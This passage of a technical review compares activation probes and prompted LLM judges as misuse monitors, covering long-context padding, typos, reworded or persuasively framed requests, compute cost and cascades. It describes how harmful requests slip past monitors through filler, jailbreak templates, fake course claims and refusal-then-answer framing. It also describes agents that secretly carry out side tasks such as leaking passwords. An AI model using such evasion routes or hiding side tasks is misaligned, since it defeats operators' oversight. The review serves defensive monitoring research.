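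At similar false-alarm rates, the best probes and the best judge have about equal miss rates on these prompts. The counts are too small to rank them more finely. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 4% to 10% for Flash and about 1.5% to 6% for the rolling-attention probe at its looser threshold. The results at the stricter threshold may also come from a different copy of the probe, because the researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest weighted error on short validation data.

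### Why did Flash and Pro cope so well?

*Classifier Context Rot*, the other study of judges on inputs this long, found that newer and stronger models missed far more after 800,000 tokens than on short transcripts. The Gemini test was probably easier for a judge, which would explain why the two results seem to conflict.

One reason is where the harmful content sits in the input. Guards and prompted judges tend to do worst when it is in the middle. Kramár and colleagues never put the request exactly in the middle, although the position just before the last repository could be close if the prompt contains only a few repositories. The paper doesn't report misses by position.

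The type of filler also matters, because a request written in English stands out among code files, whereas a malicious command in a coding session looks much like the hundreds of commands around it. Flash also only had to identify what the user was asking for, while the judges in the firewall test had to determine whether an agent's action was a legitimate part of its job.

Filler before a request can change the activations on it, and the previous section left open whether this hides the request from a probe. In two of the three positions, at the end and just before the last repository, a lot of code came before the request. The rolling-attention probe still caught 97% of the attacks across all three positions. Even if all seven of its misses came from one position with a third of the attacks, it would have caught about 91% there. Ordinary code in front of a request therefore doesn't seem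 to hide it from a probe that looks at short windows, though an attacker who searched for text that changes the activations might do better.

### What else could explain the differences?

The long attacks use different requests from the short ones, so the change in a monitor's miss rate reflects both the padding and any difference in the difficulty of the requests. The requests differ partly because Kramár and colleagues, as a precaution, dropped the 1,711 candidate long attacks (out of 2,147) whose requests also appeared in the short training data. Easier requests could easily explain a drop from 8.6% to 6.1%, but a difference in difficulty could not easily explain a rise from 13.7% to 99.1%.

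The filler poses a subtler problem, because a monitor might flag an attack based on the code around it. The researchers chose repositories related to each query, so a request for an exploit may sit among security tools while a harmless coding query sits among ordinary libraries. The mean probe's near-total failure suggests that the surrounding code didn't score high on average, but a probe that looks for the highest-scoring window needs only a few suspicious lines to flag an input. Pairing the same repositories with harmless queries would show whether the filler triggers the flags.

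The researchers also chose the probes and judge prompts differently. They compared many probe designs and selected one for further work after seeing the test results, which makes probes look somewhat better than they would on new data. For the judges, they tried eight other prompts on short data, and none reduced both misses and false alarms compared with the original.

The paper's error bars don't resolve this, because those for probes show how much the result would change with another 100 training runs, while those for judges show the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts. Both kinds of uncertainty matter for a comparison. On overall error, the intervals are wide enough that Kramár and colleagues decline to recommend a single probe design.

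The study covers only one kind of misuse, cyberattacks, and one family of models, all from 2025. Cyberattacks are especially hard to detect because harmful requests closely resemble defensive security work. In another domain, both kinds of monitor might raise fewer false alarms on long inputs, and their ranking could change.

### Does training on long prompts help?

The attention probe missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on short prompts and 1.3% when its training included long ones. Its false alarm rate on long prompts rose from zero to 1.2%. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 231 and 812, so the test sample was probably slightly different. The softmax rule can therefore handle a million tokens if the probe learns to give harmful tokens enough weight, which it doesn't learn from short examples.

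Probes are hard to train on long prompts because of the amount of data. Researchers usually save the activations once and load them all into memory. If each activation has 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations take up 10 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt and 10 gigabytes for a million-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues could not fit their long prompts into their processors' memory, even on large clusters. They had to write a system to move activations in and out, and training cost 22 times as much as with short prompts.

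With better aggregation, the rolling-attention probe did nearly as well after training only on short prompts, missing 3.0% of long attacks. It had lower overall error than the ordinary attention probe in more than 99% of resamples, so this advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, and independently found MultiMax early in the search. The final design combines the highest and lowest values over all tokens, and it missed 4.8% of long attacks with 1.7% false alarms. Its overall error, which also covers short prompts, conversations and jailbreaks, was 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts.

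That comparison slightly favors the AlphaEvolve design. Its weights were trained on short data, but the search that chose the design scored candidates partly on long prompts. An operator who wants to copy the approach would still need some long prompts for testing, though far fewer than for training.

Results on short text would have been a poor guide to choosing a probe for long inputs. In a separate test on short classification tasks, such as recognising political news, the ordinary attention probe was among the best designs, and the rolling-attention probe with MultiMax aggregation did slightly worse.

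### Probes and newer judges on agent transcripts

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that used stronger models for both the probes and the judges. It tested them on AI agents that secretly carry out a harmful side task while doing a job for a user. The agents were Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

The researchers used two benchmarks. SHADE-Arena mostly involves office work, and its side tasks include an unauthorised bank transfer. BashArena involves system administration, with side tasks such as disabling a firewall or leaking passwords. In both, the agent's first step towards the side task and every step after it count as harmful. Recall is the share of these steps that are flagged, so a long episode counts many times.

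The probes were trained to detect false statements. To use them on an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer twice, once as "No" and once as "Yes". The step's score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The judges read the transcript up to that step and rate how suspicious it is from 0 to 100.

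In the BashArena results below, each monitor's threshold gives a 1% false-alarm rate on the same steps. The probe is the covariance probe, which uses the activations' average and how they vary together. AUROC is in brackets.

| Agent | Covariance probe | Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | Agent judging its own transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73% (0.980) | 35% (0.976) | 42% (0.957) |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 66% (0.972) | 51% (0.967) | no usable threshold (0.866) |
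| Kimi K3 | 92% (0.991) | 48% (0.967) | 76% (0.978) |

The probe won in every case. For Qwen, its recall was twice that of Claude Haiku 5.5, although their AUROCs were almost the same.

On Qwen's SHADE-Arena episodes, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best judge 0.977. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the covariance probe caught 73% of harmful steps, while Qwen's own judgement caught 30%. For Kimi K3, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% and the best probe 64.5%.

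Which method misses more also depends on the threshold. At a threshold allowing 5% false alarms on SHADE-Arena, Haiku caught 89% of Nemotron's harmful steps and the best probe caught 79%. For Kimi K3, Sol caught 92% and the best probe caught 89%. The best probe kept a clear lead only for Qwen.

Part of the probes' advantage at a 1% false-positive rate comes from their finer-grained scores. A judge that gives more than 1% of harmless steps the maximum score of 100 has no threshold that flags only 1% of them. On BashArena, Sol scored 100 or hit its provider's safety block on 5% to 12% of harmless steps, so it had no such threshold. Coarse scoring is a drawback for an operator who needs few false alarms, but it is unrelated to padding.

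Refusals also complicate the comparison. The commercial judges sometimes declined to assess a step, or their provider blocked the request. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted these cases as maximum suspicion, which helps a judge if it mostly refuses harmful steps. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of Qwen's harmful steps on SHADE-Arena, but it also refused 5% of the harmless ones, which was enough to leave it without a usable threshold at a 1% false positive rate.

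### Did the probes and judges have the same evidence?

The agents received the side task in their system prompt, the instructions a model gets before the user's first message. The judges' input included neither this prompt nor the agents' reasoning. The probes used the agent's own activations, which may carry information from the system prompt. For Kimi K3, the activations also covered the agent's earlier reasoning. A probe might therefore detect that the agent has a secret instruction, which a judge has to infer from the agent's actions.

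This difference makes sense for monitoring agents, because a real agent's hidden aim would not appear in the transcript either. But it makes the results a poor guide to padded user requests, where both monitors receive the harmful text in the input.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also changed the probes' question between benchmarks but kept the judges' prompts the same. On BashArena, they asked the probes specifically about a hidden side task, because a more general question led to false alarms in the long episodes. The specific question raised AUROC by up to 0.12 for one of the simpler probes on Kimi K3. The covariance probe scored at least 0.97 on that agent with every question they tried.

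### Episode length in *Telling FIBS*

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't break their results down by episode length, so we can't tell from their study whether the probes' lead grows or shrinks as transcripts get longer. The covariance probe's recall was 73% on both SHADE-Arena, where Qwen's episodes averaged 31 steps, and BashArena, where they averaged 67. But the tasks and the question also differed between the two benchmarks, which could hide an effect of length.

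When Nemotron judged its own work in harmless SHADE-Arena episodes, the transcript was too long for the model's input at 228 steps. The researchers left these steps out of its results, so its false-alarm rate omits some of the longest inputs.

The probes read only the added question and answer, so they may be vulnerable to padding, as the last-token probe is. However, their training data included about 1,760 long examples, with a median length of 54,000 tokens.

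Probe performance also depends on the quality of the monitored model. On SHADE-Arena, the covariance probe caught only 14% of harmful steps by the smallest agent, Qwen3.5-2B, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Flash Lite's failure on long prompts suggests that judges are similarly limited by the quality of their own model. An operator can use a stronger judge to monitor a small deployed model, but a probe must use the activations of the model it monitors.

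### Long inputs without dilution

Activation monitors can also fail on long inputs that contain little or no filler. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested a detector that compares the last token's activations with those of 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples and bases its score on the closest ones. The detector needs no training, but it runs the model with an instruction to classify the input, which makes it partly a judge.

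The examples were at most 256 tokens long. On content-moderation prompts of similar length, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.742 across two small models. On prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, it fell to 0.554, close to chance.

Ronchetti attributes much of the failure to a shift in the activations. As a prompt gets longer, its last-token activation moves away from those of the short examples, whatever the content. Dilution can't be the main reason, because the harmful topic ran throughout these long prompts, and a simple text comparison could detect it about equally well from the first, middle or last 256 tokens.

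Adding a second set of examples with longer prompts, and using that set for long inputs, raised the AUROC to 0.722. Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828. As in the Gemini study, the choice of examples and where the detector read the activations made a large difference, with the underlying model unchanged.

In a padding test, a probe's misses on long inputs may therefore come from length as well as dilution. Chen and colleagues used repeated-passage inputs to separate the two effects for guards, and the same inputs would separate them for probes.

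### The missing experiment

A brief search of recent preprints turned up no study that varies the amount of padding and compares a probe with a generative judge on the same inputs at matched false-alarm rates. Chen and colleagues varied padding carefully but tested only guards. Kramár and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor, but only on short prompts and prompts near the maximum length, with different requests at each length. Hollinsworth and colleagues matched false-alarm rates but did not vary length.

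Such a study would put the same requests into inputs of several lengths, use the same filler with harmless requests, and set each monitor's threshold separately at every length. It would also need a judge that gives a fine-grained score, such as the logit margin, instead of a yes-or-no answer.

The main practical obstacle is getting enough test inputs. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 6% miss rate and a 3% one, researchers would need about 750 attacks per monitor at each length, three times as many as in the Gemini test. Testing both monitors on the same attacks could reduce this number, depending on how often they miss the same ones. Strict thresholds require even more harmless inputs. Among 812 long prompts, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about eight false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% means fewer than one.

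## Which holds up better when wording, source or framing changes?

Real inputs can differ from the data used to build a monitor in ways other than padding. They may come from new sources, contain typos, or present a harmful request as research. Judges have mostly handled harmful requests from new sources better than probes have, but a sentence or two of misleading framing can fool some judges. Nearly all of this evidence comes from short text, so we can't tell from it which monitor handles padding better, though it does show which cues each kind of monitor tends to depend on.

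### Training on synthetic conversations

McKenzie and colleagues report some of the best results for probes on unfamiliar data. They trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's answer could have serious consequences. All the training conversations were written by GPT-4o, and the probes were tested on six other datasets, including real chats, medical notes and requests to assistants that use tools. A request for medical advice can be high-stakes without being harmful, so the results apply only partly to detecting misuse.

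The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets, about level with judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters but below prompted judges of 27 and 70 billion. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the probes' recall was only 43%, compared with 55% for the best judge. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the judges could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

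Careful preparation of the training data may have helped. The first prompts GPT-4o wrote relied too heavily on a few telling words, so the researchers had it invent situations before writing the prompts. They also removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave away the label. Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target setting improved the probes significantly, and with more, the probes overtook the best prompted judge. The researchers didn't give their fine-tuned judges the same extra examples, so it is unclear which kind of monitor gains more from them.

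Single words could still mislead the attention probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency". A little harmless text could also hide a harmful request. The probe's score dropped when a request for help harassing people followed one for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. In another prompt, the probe scored "jammer" as high-stakes but put most of its attention weight on "research" and "purposes". The earlier calculation for softmax attention assumed that harmful tokens get more weight than filler. When filler gets more weight, a few words of it can be enough to make the probe miss the harm.

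In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) reused this training data with a smaller model and also trained probes for deception and sycophancy. The best aggregation rule and layer depended on the behaviour and the data. They excluded the fixed tokens of the chat template, which made up 53% of a training example and diluted the averaged signal.

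### Harm or familiar wording?

A probe can look accurate because it has learned the style of the harmful examples in its training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes on seven models to separate one harmful dataset from one harmless one. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same two datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

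When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether these prompts were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 99.5% of the HarmBench requests when prompted as a judge, while the better of its two probes flagged 29%.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased them to change the sentence pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

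A classifier based on word counts was almost as accurate as the probes on prompts from the training sources, usually above 95%. The probes' high accuracy on these prompts is therefore no evidence that they have found a representation of harm.

This was an unusually hard test of generalisation. Each probe was trained on at most 500 examples from one harmful source and 500 from one harmless source, so it could separate them using any difference between the two sources. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at a fixed threshold, and a lower one might catch some of the harmful requests the probes missed. The judges' test was easier because it left out the harmless rewrites and the XSTest prompts.

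### Leaving out a whole dataset

Training on more sources reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, trained last-token probes on 17 of them, tested the probes on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

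Results varied widely between datasets. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 43% of HarmBench requests and 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. A probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. The Llama probe's false alarm rate ranged from 0.4% on everyday questions and instructions to 17.4% on emails from the company Enron. An operator who tuned the threshold on everyday requests could get a false alarm rate over forty times as high on company emails.

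The way researchers build benchmarks encourages such failures. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could predict the label for those datasets by recognising the source. The source is easy to recognise, since a separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time.

Fomin also examined the 50 features with the largest weights in a related probe. When he left out certain datasets, 14 of these features lost at least half their weight or changed sign, which suggests that they depended on the source. But removing all 14 barely changed the AUROC, so they can't explain the gap on their own. None of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

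Fomin then compared the probe with Llama Guard and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge. In the table, the probe's threshold is 0.9, which gives a false-alarm rate close to the judges'.

| Share flagged | Llama Guard | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful content | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in documents or emails | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
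| Instructions hidden in tool results | not applicable | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The judges did best on openly harmful requests, and the probe did best on hidden instructions. Much of this difference comes from training. Llama Guard's developers trained it to moderate conversations, and it cannot take descriptions of an agent's tools as input. The probe's training data excluded the test dataset but included hidden instructions from other datasets. Its lead on hidden instructions therefore comes partly from training on similar attacks rather than from reading activations.

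Changing a few words in a judge's prompt can also alter its behaviour as much as a new dataset alters a probe's. With four different prompts, the prompted judge's recall on hidden instructions ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt with the highest recall told the model to act as a security analyst, and made the judge flag 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. At a 3.5% false-alarm rate, the best usable prompt caught 46% of hidden instructions and the probe caught 68%.

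### Reworded prompts and the model's own refusal

A monitor is most useful when it catches requests that the model fails to refuse. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests whether probes do this. It compares 38 activation readers (probes and similar detectors) on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The probes read activations either at the last token of the user's instruction or at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by either point, but the activation at the later one also determines how the reply begins. A probe there may therefore detect that the model is about to refuse rather than that the request is harmful.

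The test set had 2,248 prompts whose wording pointed to the wrong label. Some harmful requests contained slang or misspellings, and others came with a persuasive justification or a jailbreak template. Some harmless prompts were innocent questions in the same kind of jailbreak template, and others were ordinary instructions with a violent word added, such as a request for synonyms that the user could "murder" in an essay.

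One of the readers was Latent Guard, a published method that checks whether an activation is closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. The researchers also trained classifiers on the text alone. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. The figures below are medians over the 15 models.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
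|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.81 | 32% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

On ordinary prompts from familiar sources, every activation reader had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, a classifier based on words and word pairs, weighted by their distinctiveness, separated harmful from harmless prompts better than Latent Guard in all 15 models. The word classifier was trained on 2,000 examples per class and Latent Guard on 100, but giving Latent Guard 2,000 per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

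The linear probe did better, but overall it was no better than a classifier trained on the same examples using sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate text model. Access to the monitored model's activations gave a clear advantage mainly on requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's.

In the table, only the readings taken just before the reply beat the model's refusal, by 44% to 32%. Within each model, the gain is smaller, with a median of 7 points, and it is clear in 12 of the 15 models. But most of this gain comes from reading the model's decision to refuse.

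Mishra and colleagues showed this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. If a monitor's scores depended only on the text, it would rank these prompts the same way for both models, so it couldn't match both sets of refusals. The researchers used a statistic that is zero for such a monitor. On the reworded prompts, it was 0.42 for Latent Guard when read just before the reply, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. All monitors read at the end of the instruction scored between 0.05 and 0.15.

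Of the 38 readers, those with a value of 0.25 or more caught 4 to 10 points more than the refusal did, while those with 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points. Training a linear probe at the later position on more examples labelled for harm turned an 8-point gain into a small loss, as its scores followed the refusal decision less closely.

The researchers' method of counting refusals also inflated the gain. They searched for set phrases, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. Of 135 sampled replies that counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful prompts counted as refused and 18% of those counted as answered. For many of the prompts in that 18%, the model had probably already refused or heavily softened its reply.

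A score that follows the refusal decision is a poor backup for it, because a framing that persuades the model to answer will usually lower the score too. Llama Guard 3 is independent of the monitored model, so its figure of 40% is more useful to an operator than a similar figure from a refusal detector. Even so, in each of three models examined more closely, between half and three quarters of the harmful requests with a persuasive justification got an answer and passed both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard at either position.

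The results also depended on which harmless prompts were used to set the thresholds. When these were only the prompts with violent words, the linear probe at the end of the instruction caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the refusal did, but it also flagged 59% of the harmless questions in jailbreak templates. More training had made the probe robust to alarming words but not to the templates.

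Mishra and colleagues tested only probes that read a single token position, so their results do not show how the Gemini study's rolling-window probes, which combine scores over many tokens, would perform on the same prompts. Llama Guard 3 may also have seen some of the public benchmarks during training, which would inflate its score.

### Typos near the end of a prompt

A probe that reads a single position can also fail because of typing errors. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added an average of 3.3 typing errors to each prompt, such as a wrong neighbouring key in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the recall of a last-token probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so it again reflected little of the loss at a strict threshold.

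The errors changed the direction of the activations, with little effect on their length. At a misspelt word, the activation turned by 43° to 56° on average in the three models tested. For an activation of length R, a turn by an angle θ moves it a distance of

2R · sin(θ/2)

Rotating an activation by 50° therefore moves it by 85% of its length, and rotating it by 5° moves it by 9%. A linear probe's score before the sigmoid can change by at most this distance times the length of the probe's weight vector. The probe reads the last token, so errors there can affect its score the most.

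The disturbance fades quickly in later tokens. About ten tokens after a typo, the turn was less than 15% of its original size. Each later token has its own content and draws on many earlier tokens, so one misspelt word has little influence on it. David and colleagues used this to repair the probe by appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens to the prompt and training the probe to read that text's last token instead. The system can reuse what the model has already computed for the prompt, run the probe, and discard the extra text before the model replies.

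With this suffix, recall was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with typos. Training the original probe on prompts with typos helped less, raising its recall on them to 93.8%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network that still read only the last token didn't help.

Probes that read many tokens barely needed repair when the errors were near the end of the text. Most of them had more trouble with typos throughout the text. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe lost at a 1% false-alarm rate.

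| Probe | Typos near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| MultiMax | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The same mechanism explains these losses and the effect of padding. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a few bad tokens, but hundreds of them shift the mean.

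David and colleagues did not test judges on the misspelt prompts, but they did check whether the models still understood them by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare replies with and without typos. The models understood the same intent in 94.6% of cases, which suggests that a judge would also cope with most of the errors. But typos in every second word changed the replies more often, and sometimes led a model to answer a harmful request that it had refused without the typos.

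Prompts from new sources hurt performance far more than typos did. When the researchers held out whole datasets and reset the threshold for each one, the last-token probe's recall on clean prompts was 38.9% at a 1% false-alarm rate, averaged over the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts. The suffix raised it to 47.2%. Deliberate evasion can hurt performance even more. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on ordinary prompts blocked none of the prompts optimised to evade it.

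### Asking the model to classify the input

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, examined whether the content of the suffix matters. They appended different instructions to prompts from 13 benchmarks and again tested probes on datasets left out of training. One suffix was an instruction to start the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They took the probe's reading at the end of this instruction, before the model wrote anything.

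For a last-token probe, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, whose probe was already close to the maximum. Results improved in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. An unrelated sentence about the ocean had almost no effect on Llama and Qwen but raised Gemma's score by 1.3 points, so part of Gemma's improvement came from reading the probe later.

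Even asking for a classification into the meaningless categories "A" and "B" raised AUROC by 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma, about as much as naming the categories malicious and benign. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify makes the activations of harmful prompts from different sources more alike. Naming the real categories did, however, improve recall at a 1% false-alarm rate.

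As with last-token probes, AUROC rose for attention, MultiMax and mean-type probes, by an average of 0.4 to 4.5 points across five suffixes, depending on the model. But some instructions lowered AUROC on particular data. For example, telling Llama just to read the message carefully reduced a last-token probe's AUROC from 83 to 63 on attempts to extract a password.

A probe with such a suffix is close to a judge, because in both cases the model processes an instruction to classify. The probe learns from labelled examples how to read the resulting activations, whereas a judge relies on the words the model would produce. Hollinsworth and colleagues similarly added a question and a ready-made answer after each step of an agent's work.

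Neither suffix study tested long padding, and their gains may not carry over to it. A suffix helps with typos because a single token's influence fades with distance, but the influence of a two-line request in a million-token prompt might also fade before it reaches the suffix. Both suffix studies and Fomin's study come from researchers at the company Zenity and rely heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, so they are not fully independent evidence.

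### Reassuring sentences around a harmful answer

For judges, the closest equivalent to these tests is a change in how an answer sounds. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a fixed sentence or short paragraph before or after each of 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from a public benchmark, without altering the original text. They checked how often each of eight judges changed a correct verdict.

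The table covers the additions meant to make harmful answers sound safe. It shows the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe".

| Added text | GPT-4o-mini | Llama Guard 4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Reflection on ethics | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Imitation of careful reasoning | 2.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
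| Closing warning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claim that the text is for a university course | 1.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Refusal, then a "hypothetical" answer | 19.9% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the additions had little effect on most judges. The four additions that changed only the tone rarely flipped a verdict, and the largest effects came from text that made a new claim. A false statement about a university course caused the most errors in Llama Guard 4, while a refusal followed by the unchanged harmful answer caused the most in GPT-4o-mini. Two other general-purpose judges, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, changed at most 3.5% of these verdicts. Sentences meant to make refusals sound dangerous changed no more than 2.3% of any language model's correct verdicts.

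The opening refusal is only 28 words long, so dilution probably doesn't explain its effect. The effect fits the earlier suspicion that guards missed harmful answers with a long refusal attached partly because they detected a refusal. Eiras and colleagues, who ran the long-refusal test, also found that changing an answer's style could raise guards' miss rates.

Repeating the check does little to fix these errors. Zhou and colleagues ran the judges three times on the altered answers and took the majority verdict, but GPT-4o-mini was still wrong on 18.2% of the answers that opened with a refusal. Llama Guard 4 flipped its verdict in all three runs on 11.9% of the answers that began with the claim about a course. The errors were concentrated in certain topics. With the addition that misled each judge most, neither changed its verdict on any answer about malware, but GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict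 on almost half of the answers involving disinformation.

The general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized models, and the answers came from models several years old. The researchers also did not test any probes, so we don't know whether the same sentences would mislead one. The closest comparison is the study by Mishra and colleagues, in which persuasive justifications got many harmful requests past both Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3.

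A different prompt removed most of GPT-4o-mini's weakness to opening refusals. The original prompt already included a warning that a refusal followed by harmful details is unsafe, but the opening refusal still flipped 19.9% of correct verdicts. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content, reduced this to 1.7%. An operator can change a judge's prompt without collecting new data, whereas correcting a probe's learned cues usually requires new labelled examples and retraining.

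## What does each monitor cost, and what does combining them gain?

A linear probe needs tens of thousands of times less computation per token than a mid-sized judge. A company can therefore run a probe on all its traffic and use the judge only for inputs the probe flags. This arrangement, called a cascade, can be more accurate than either monitor alone, but an attack that the probe misses never reaches the judge.

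### Operations per token

Applying a linear probe takes one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation. A probe on all L layers of a model with activations of width d therefore takes 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and width 4,096, which comes to about 377,000 operations.

A judge uses nearly all its parameters on every token, with one multiplication and one addition for each, so a judge with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token. An 8-billion-parameter judge performs about 16 billion, about 42,000 times as many as the probe. Mixture-of-experts judges use only some of their parameters for each token, so they perform fewer than 2N operations.

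The 2N rule leaves out attention. In each layer of width d, a token's attention takes roughly 4d operations for every earlier token. Averaged over an input of n tokens, this adds 2Ldn operations per token across L layers. In a judge with 32 layers of width 4,096, a common shape for 8 billion parameters, attention takes as many operations as everything else at about 61,000 tokens and 15 times as many at 900,000.

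| Monitor | Operations per token | Operations for 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 7.4 billion |
| Linear probe, all 46 layers | 377,000 | 339 billion |
| 8-billion-parameter judge, without attention | 16 billion | 14,400 trillion |
| The same judge, with attention | 252 billion (average) | 227,000 trillion |

If attention is left out, running the all-layer probe over 900,000 tokens takes as much compute as running the judge over 21 tokens, so the judge takes 42,000 times as much compute as the probe on this input. Including attention raises the ratio to about 670,000. The ratio would be smaller for models in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens.

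More elaborate probes are still cheap. The Gemini probes first pass each activation through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, which takes about 840,000 operations if the activation has 4,096 numbers. An attention probe also avoids the growing cost of attention in a language model. Kramár and colleagues show that it only has to keep a running average A and a running total of weights Z for each head. When a token arrives with weight e^q and value v, the probe adds e^q to Z and then updates the average:

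A_new = A + (e^q / Z_new) · (v − A)

Each token takes the same amount of work however many came before it.

### What the count leaves out

A probe adds so little compute only because the monitored model has to process the input anyway. An operator who wanted to screen a prompt before the model read it would have to run the model's forward pass just for the probe.

A judge that reasons also has to generate text, which costs more per token than reading. *Benchmark*, a user's comparison on Google's developer forum, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading a 900,000-token prompt costs 27 cents, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning add only half a cent. But for a 1,000-token prompt, the same reasoning costs about 17 times as much as reading the prompt. In the forum test, a Gemma model with reasoning switched on cost the most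 per reply, even though its listed price was the lowest of the three models.

Repeated calls add to the judge's bill too, as when a guard checks a long input in pieces.

Probes take more work before deployment. Someone has to collect labelled examples, and an operator generally has to retrain the probe when the model changes, because its weights fit only the model it was trained on. Long training inputs multiplied the cost of training the Gemini attention probe by 22.

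The storage a probe needs depends on how many layers it reads. One layer's activations for a very long prompt fill several gigabytes, and 46 layers need 46 times as much. This probably explains why the two companies give opposite advice. Kramár and colleagues save activations to disk because their probes read a single layer and they wanted to try many designs on the same data. Cunningham and colleagues use probes that read every layer. They found that moving saved activations took far longer than recomputing them, so they run the model again during training.

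### A cascade with two thresholds

Let p(x) be the probe's score for input x, and let t₁ and t₂ be a lower and an upper threshold. The cascade's verdict is

- harmless, if p(x) ≤ t₁
- the judge's verdict, if t₁ < p(x) < t₂
- harmful, if p(x) ≥ t₂

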